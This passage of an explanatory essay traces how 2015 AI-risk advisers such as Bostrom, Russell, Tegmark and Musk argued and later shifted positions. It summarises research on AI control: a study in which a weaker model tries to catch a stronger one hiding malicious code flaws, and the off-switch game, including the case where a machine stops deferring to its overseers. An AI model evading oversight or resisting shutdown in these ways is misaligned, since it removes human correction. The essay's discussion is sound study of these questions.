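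Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a possible solution. In this approach, a machine observes what people do and infers the goals that would explain their behaviour. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner values coffee, without adopting the goal of drinking coffee itself. Russell did not think this would be easy, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed. He was still fairly optimistic, because there is a vast record of human behaviour to learn from and companies have good commercial reasons to solve the problem. He also thought that a machine unsure of what people valued could ask them before doing anything serious. Russell had a more definite idea than Bostrom of what researchers should try, though Bostrom had described the danger in more detail.

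Two advisers wrote about the moral status of machines. Shanahan (2015) argued in *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* that human-level AI would have to be aware of the world, because it would need language and people use language mainly to talk about the world. He saw no obvious reason why it would have to be able to suffer. But he thought it would probably have goals, and he wondered whether it would suffer in some sense if people constantly thwarted them. He suspected that nobody would know until such machines existed, when it might be too late to decide against building them.

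Church, the geneticist, wrote on Edge that he was a machine that thinks, "dangerously capable of self-reprogramming" and able to stop others from cutting off his power supply. He was joking that people already have the traits that worried Bostrom in AI. According to CSER, Church also considered how human rights might apply to AI.

Gopnik was the most sceptical of the six about what machines could do. In *Can Machines Ever Be As Smart As Three-Year-Olds?*, Gopnik (2015) pointed out that computers could recognise a cat only after people had labelled huge numbers of pictures, whereas a baby needs just a few examples. Children also invent new hypotheses, and until someone understood how, she wrote, the most powerful computers would be "no match for the smallest and weakest humans".

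Much of this is now out of date. AI models learn mostly from unlabelled data, and they can often pick up a new task from a few examples. They have also found original mathematical proofs, although children's creativity remains largely unexplained. Gopnik was right that children learn from far less data than AI models, and they still do. She did not discuss whether AI was dangerous.

### Objections and replies

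Rees (2015), in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, thought that people disagreed about how fast AI was advancing, not about where it was heading. This was true of some critics, such as the unnamed people Russell mentioned who saw no conceivable risk for centuries. Russell replied that Ernest Rutherford had confidently dismissed atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that the critics were wrong about AI.

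Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, wrote that most of the AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference thought it more likely than not that machines would match people at all cognitive tasks within our lifetime. People who attend a conference on the future of AI may expect more from AI than their colleagues do. But in an undated Massive Science interview, *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he made an argument that did not depend on these forecasts. He accepted that "Yann", presumably the AI researcher Yann LeCun, might be right that such machines are a long way off, but thought it better to prepare a little too early than a little too late. Given the progress of the past decade, it is very hard to defend the view that they are centuries away.

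Brooks doubted the risk for a more technical reason. In an essay that MIRI excerpted, he described a program that could correctly label a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy but lacked the understanding of a person who gives the same answer. He thought that inferring from such programs that AI might run out of control was like seeing a better car engine and concluding that warp drives were coming soon. He considered these fears "not even remotely well grounded". He also warned that deep learning, the method behind such programs, might reach a dead end. That has not happened, and the leading AI systems now depend on deep learning. This weakens his case that powerful AI was far away, but greater ability does not in itself show that people will lose control of AI.

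The philosopher Alva Noë wrote in WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) that nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. He thought programs such as Siri displayed the intelligence and interests of the people who made them. His standard was whether a machine has concerns of its own, so better test results would not settle whether it is intelligent. But Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that plans well, whether or not it has such concerns.

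Norvig's objection was about what intelligence can achieve, however soon it arrives, so it does not fit Rees's description. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the news from the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one either. He added that some problems would need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Tegmark rejected the claim that machines could not control people, arguing that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Norvig was probably right that superintelligence could not solve every problem, but a machine could outwit people without doing so.

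Other critics doubted whether the people who were worried knew enough about AI. Tegmark reported that when someone at the conference mentioned the claim that the worried people did not understand how computers work, the AI researchers there "laughed hard". That was a weak reply, because Hawking and Musk were not AI researchers, and Hawking's standing as a physicist gave him no special insight into how fast a machine could redesign itself. But the objection could not apply to Russell, and the reasoning in Bostrom's book does not depend on who repeated it.

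Some also complained that the public was getting a distorted picture. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, compared the idea of an AI takeover to an urban legend, with just enough scientific plausibility to support a frightening punch line. The software designer Kai Krause blamed Hollywood. Tegmark partly agreed, objecting that journalists had called the moderate open letter "apocalyptic" within a day. He did not mention Musk's remark about a demon or Hawking's about the end of the human race, though both had made such stories easier to write.

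The objection that has held up best is that distant dangers took attention away from nearer ones. Norvig wrote on Edge that unemployment and inequality were his most serious concern about future AI. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan accepted that people might eventually need to worry about all-powerful machines, but argued that they should first worry about letting machines make decisions beyond the machines' intelligence, especially when nobody understood how the machines worked.

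Russell replied that research on value alignment would help with both kinds of danger, since household robots and self-driving cars would also need to share many human values. His argument is stronger for badly chosen goals than for unemployment, which a perfectly obedient machine could still cause. The advisers had also considered jobs, however. The spring article had warned of "great dislocation" in the economy, and the first question on Tegmark's list for FLI was what would happen to people if machines gradually replaced them at work.

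## How have the surviving advisers' positions on AI changed since?

Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who mainly called for research in 2015, now want legal limits on AI development. Elon Musk still warns that AI could destroy humanity, but he also owns a company that builds AI. Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today could lose more from a long delay in launching AI than from a risky launch. All four have left CSER's advisory board and speak only for themselves.

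### Three public statements

On 22 March 2023 FLI published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, including Musk, Russell and Tegmark, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They did not object to AI research in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No leading laboratory paused.

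Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Russell, Tegmark, David Chalmers and Peter Singer signed it, as did CSER's founders Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn. It contains no demand for a pause or a law, which helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could also sign.

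Peter Norvig and Daniel Dennett also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, though both had criticized such fears in 2015. They may not have accepted Bostrom's argument, since someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to take the risk seriously. But by then the subject was respectable enough for former critics to sign.

FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, which Russell signed, went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

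The 2023 letter would have stopped any training run above a certain level of capability, but possibly for only six months. The 2025 prohibition has no end date, but companies could continue to build less capable AI. The prohibition would be harder to enforce, because a laboratory could come close to superintelligence by improving its general-purpose models, and the statement does not define when the laboratory would have to stop.

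### Musk

Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He was worried that Google, which owned DeepMind, would dominate the technology. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing its own AI.

In March 2024, just after Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its original mission, the company published emails and an account less favourable to him. It wrote that Musk had wanted majority ownership, control of the board and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company, and had also favoured a merger with Tesla. The lawsuit gave each side a reason to present the history in its own favour.

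Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before FLI published the pause letter, and launched it publicly that July. He said then that he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but that this seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He thought that a "maximally curious" AI would want humanity to survive because a world with people is more interesting than one without them.

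This is a weak argument for safety. A machine could find people interesting without caring what happens to them, just as a biologist can be fascinated by the animals in an experiment. Musk's other reason, that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, is stronger. But any developer can give the same reason, and each new competitor makes a pause harder to arrange.

Critics suspected that Musk had signed the letter to give his new company, xAI, time to catch up. The timing was consistent with this, but he had been warning about AI since 2014, long before he had an AI company of his own. In August 2024 he also supported SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill.

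The conduct of Musk's company, xAI, is easier to criticise than his motives. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a published safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic objected publicly. They worked for competitors, but FLI, which Musk had once funded, gave xAI a D that month in its *AI Safety Index*, which grades developers with the help of outside reviewers.

In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025 he put it at 20 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome. He offered no calculation for either figure. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026 or during 2027.

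### Tegmark

Tegmark has the most pessimistic published estimate of the four. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at MIT studied whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. They set models against each other in four games, including a debate and a test in which one model hides a malicious flaw in code and another looks for it. They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system were 400 points ahead on Elo, the rating scale used in chess.

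Even with the best arrangement found, supervision succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three. Tegmark estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that a race to build human-level AI would end in people losing control. The game results give some reason to doubt one method of control, but the games are much simpler than the real problem. His estimate also depends on his judgement about what companies and governments will do.

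His demands have changed partly because the 2023 letter did not stop anyone. That September he told the Guardian that executives had privately agreed with the idea of a pause but felt trapped in a race with competitors. If that is right, an appeal to the companies was never likely to work, and only a rule that binds all of them could, such as the prohibition FLI proposed in 2025.

In March 2026 Tegmark helped to organise the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which repeated the call for a prohibition on superintelligence. It also called for compulsory off-switches on powerful systems and legal liability for AI companies. Tegmark favours continuing to develop AI tools that are built for particular purposes, such as medical research, and that people can control.

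### Bostrom

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy" (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). A racist email he wrote in the 1990s became public in 2023, but this cannot explain a freeze that began in 2020. The closure startled the institute's many admirers, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit he founded.

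In *Deep Utopia*, published shortly before FHI closed, he asks what would give life meaning if advanced AI had solved humanity's practical problems and people no longer needed to work. He assumes, but does not predict, that the arrival of superintelligence has gone well. But the book shows how much he thinks people could gain, and those gains are central to his later work on timing.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. In the paper, he considers only the interests of people who are already alive.

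His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have on average 40 years left to live. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

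(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is a break-even point, not Bostrom's estimate of the danger, and it depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a break-even risk of 33 per cent. In November 2026, International Business Times UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* put the 1,400 years in its headline but described the estimate as hypothetical and unsupported by clinical evidence.

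A second model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting reduces the risk of a catastrophe, but 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay. If the initial risk is *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). When the formula gives zero or less, the model favours launching at once.

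If the risk starts at 20 per cent and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the delay is a little over nine years. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, because after that the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the benefit of another year of safety work. If researchers could reduce the risk by only 1 per cent a year, an immediate launch would be best under the model even at a risk of 50 per cent, because waiting would achieve so little.

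Bostrom then adjusts the assumptions. In the basic model, people should wait longer to launch superintelligence if they care less about the distant future or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. They should launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. The elderly, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable.

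He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before full deployment.

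Bostrom says a pause could push research into less careful countries or secret military programmes. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or computing power could build up during it and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it would end by itself when competitors caught up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months, so such a pause would be short unless competitors joined it.

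*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, which is its main limitation. If their lives count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of people alive today, and a long delay could be justified. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, and in *Superintelligence* he called reducing existential risk the principal moral priority from an impersonal perspective, one that also counts people who do not yet exist. His new conclusion therefore comes at least partly from asking a different question, and he may not have changed his mind about the old one. He had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but in the preface to a version of the paper posted on an internet forum he wrote that it "might never get done". He also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

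Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients normally decide whether to accept the risk of an operation, whereas a few companies could launch superintelligence without the consent of most of the people it might kill. Bostrom's averages could favour a launch that many young and healthy people would reasonably refuse.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who otherwise admires Bostrom, described Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" now. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, people his age have more to gain from faster AI development than young people do, but only if they survive its launch. Häggström's description is only partly fair, since Bostrom wants a pause at the most dangerous stage and writes that his analysis does not alone support any particular policy.

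Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that private companies should develop human-level AI and that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development, but would promise not to nationalise the companies. He argues that a project owned by the American government would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's population who live elsewhere.

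Bostrom accepts that shareholding would still give rich people far more influence than poor people, but argues that the realistic alternatives are worse. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 and an American national project at 0.96, if Americans shared none of the benefits with anyone else. He published the proposal in July 2025 and later wrote that he did not have "a very high level of conviction in it", but wanted people to be able to compare it with other options.

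### Russell

Russell developed his 2015 idea that machines should learn what people value into a proposal for redesigning AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine, unlike one certain of its goal, could treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

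Russell and three colleagues had worked out the mathematics in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose that a robot is considering a plan that it thinks has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of costing 10. If it goes ahead, it can expect a gain of 2 points. If it switches itself off, the gain is zero. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only bad plans, the expected gain is 6. More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the plan, the robot compares

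E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the expected value of letting a perfectly informed owner decide, and the right side is the best the robot can expect without asking. Asking is never worse, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good.

The result depends on the owner making good decisions. If the owner often stops useful plans or allows harmful ones, the robot may do better by ignoring them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, has objected that a machine might eventually learn all it could from people and then have no reason to obey them. This would be especially dangerous if the machine had been wrong from the start about how human behaviour reveals human values. It is also unclear how to give today's large models this kind of uncertainty, since their goals are not written down anywhere that an engineer could edit.

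Russell's policy demands do not depend on his own design succeeding. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that people should have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and that no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. He also wanted a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and the recall of systems that break the rules. He argued that developers' inability to prevent such behaviour was no excuse for allowing it.

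When he supported the 2025 superintelligence statement, he described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. He would accept superintelligence if its developers could show that it was safe, much as regulators allow new aircraft and medicines. Nobody yet knows how to show this, so in practice the requirement could work as a ban for a long time.

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were allowing private companies to play "Russian roulette" with everyone on earth. Bostrom had rejected the same comparison in his timing paper, citing remarks Russell made in Geneva in 2024. Bostrom argues that refusing to play is not safe either, because everyone alive will eventually die without better medicine. Russell objects that the companies have no right to take the risk on everyone else's behalf,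 and Bostrom's figures would not answer that objection even if they were correct.

### Gopnik's dissent

Alison Gopnik still doubts the picture of AI that these warnings assume. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), she and three colleagues argued that such models are better understood as a way of organising and passing on human knowledge, like writing, print or libraries, than as intelligent agents. This view is useful for thinking about a chatbot that summarises what people have written, but less convincing for the systems of late 2026, which can carry out long tasks on their own. Such systems may be hard to control even if they are cultural technologies.

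### The four positions compared

Russell and Tegmark now hold similar positions on policy, though Tegmark is more willing to give a numerical estimate of the danger. Musk signed the 2023 letter with them but has since joined the race to develop advanced AI that the letter was meant to pause. Of the four, only Bostrom has argued at length that delaying AI could be more dangerous to people alive today than developing it.

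| Adviser | How serious is the risk? | Should development stop or slow? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About a 20 per cent chance of annihilation (February 2025) | He would pause if he could, but thinks it unrealistic and builds AI himself | Companies, with government oversight |
| Max Tegmark | More than a 90 per cent chance of losing control if the race continues (2025) | Stop work on superintelligence, but continue with controllable tools | Governments, after scientific consensus and with public support |
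| Nick Bostrom | Substantial, but he gives no single estimate and models risks from 1 to 99 per cent (2026) | Move quickly to the necessary capability, then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment | Companies with shareholders worldwide, under government rules (2025) |
| Stuart Russell | Possible extinction, and far too high for companies to impose on everyone (2026) | No superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe | Governments, with the burden of proof on developers |
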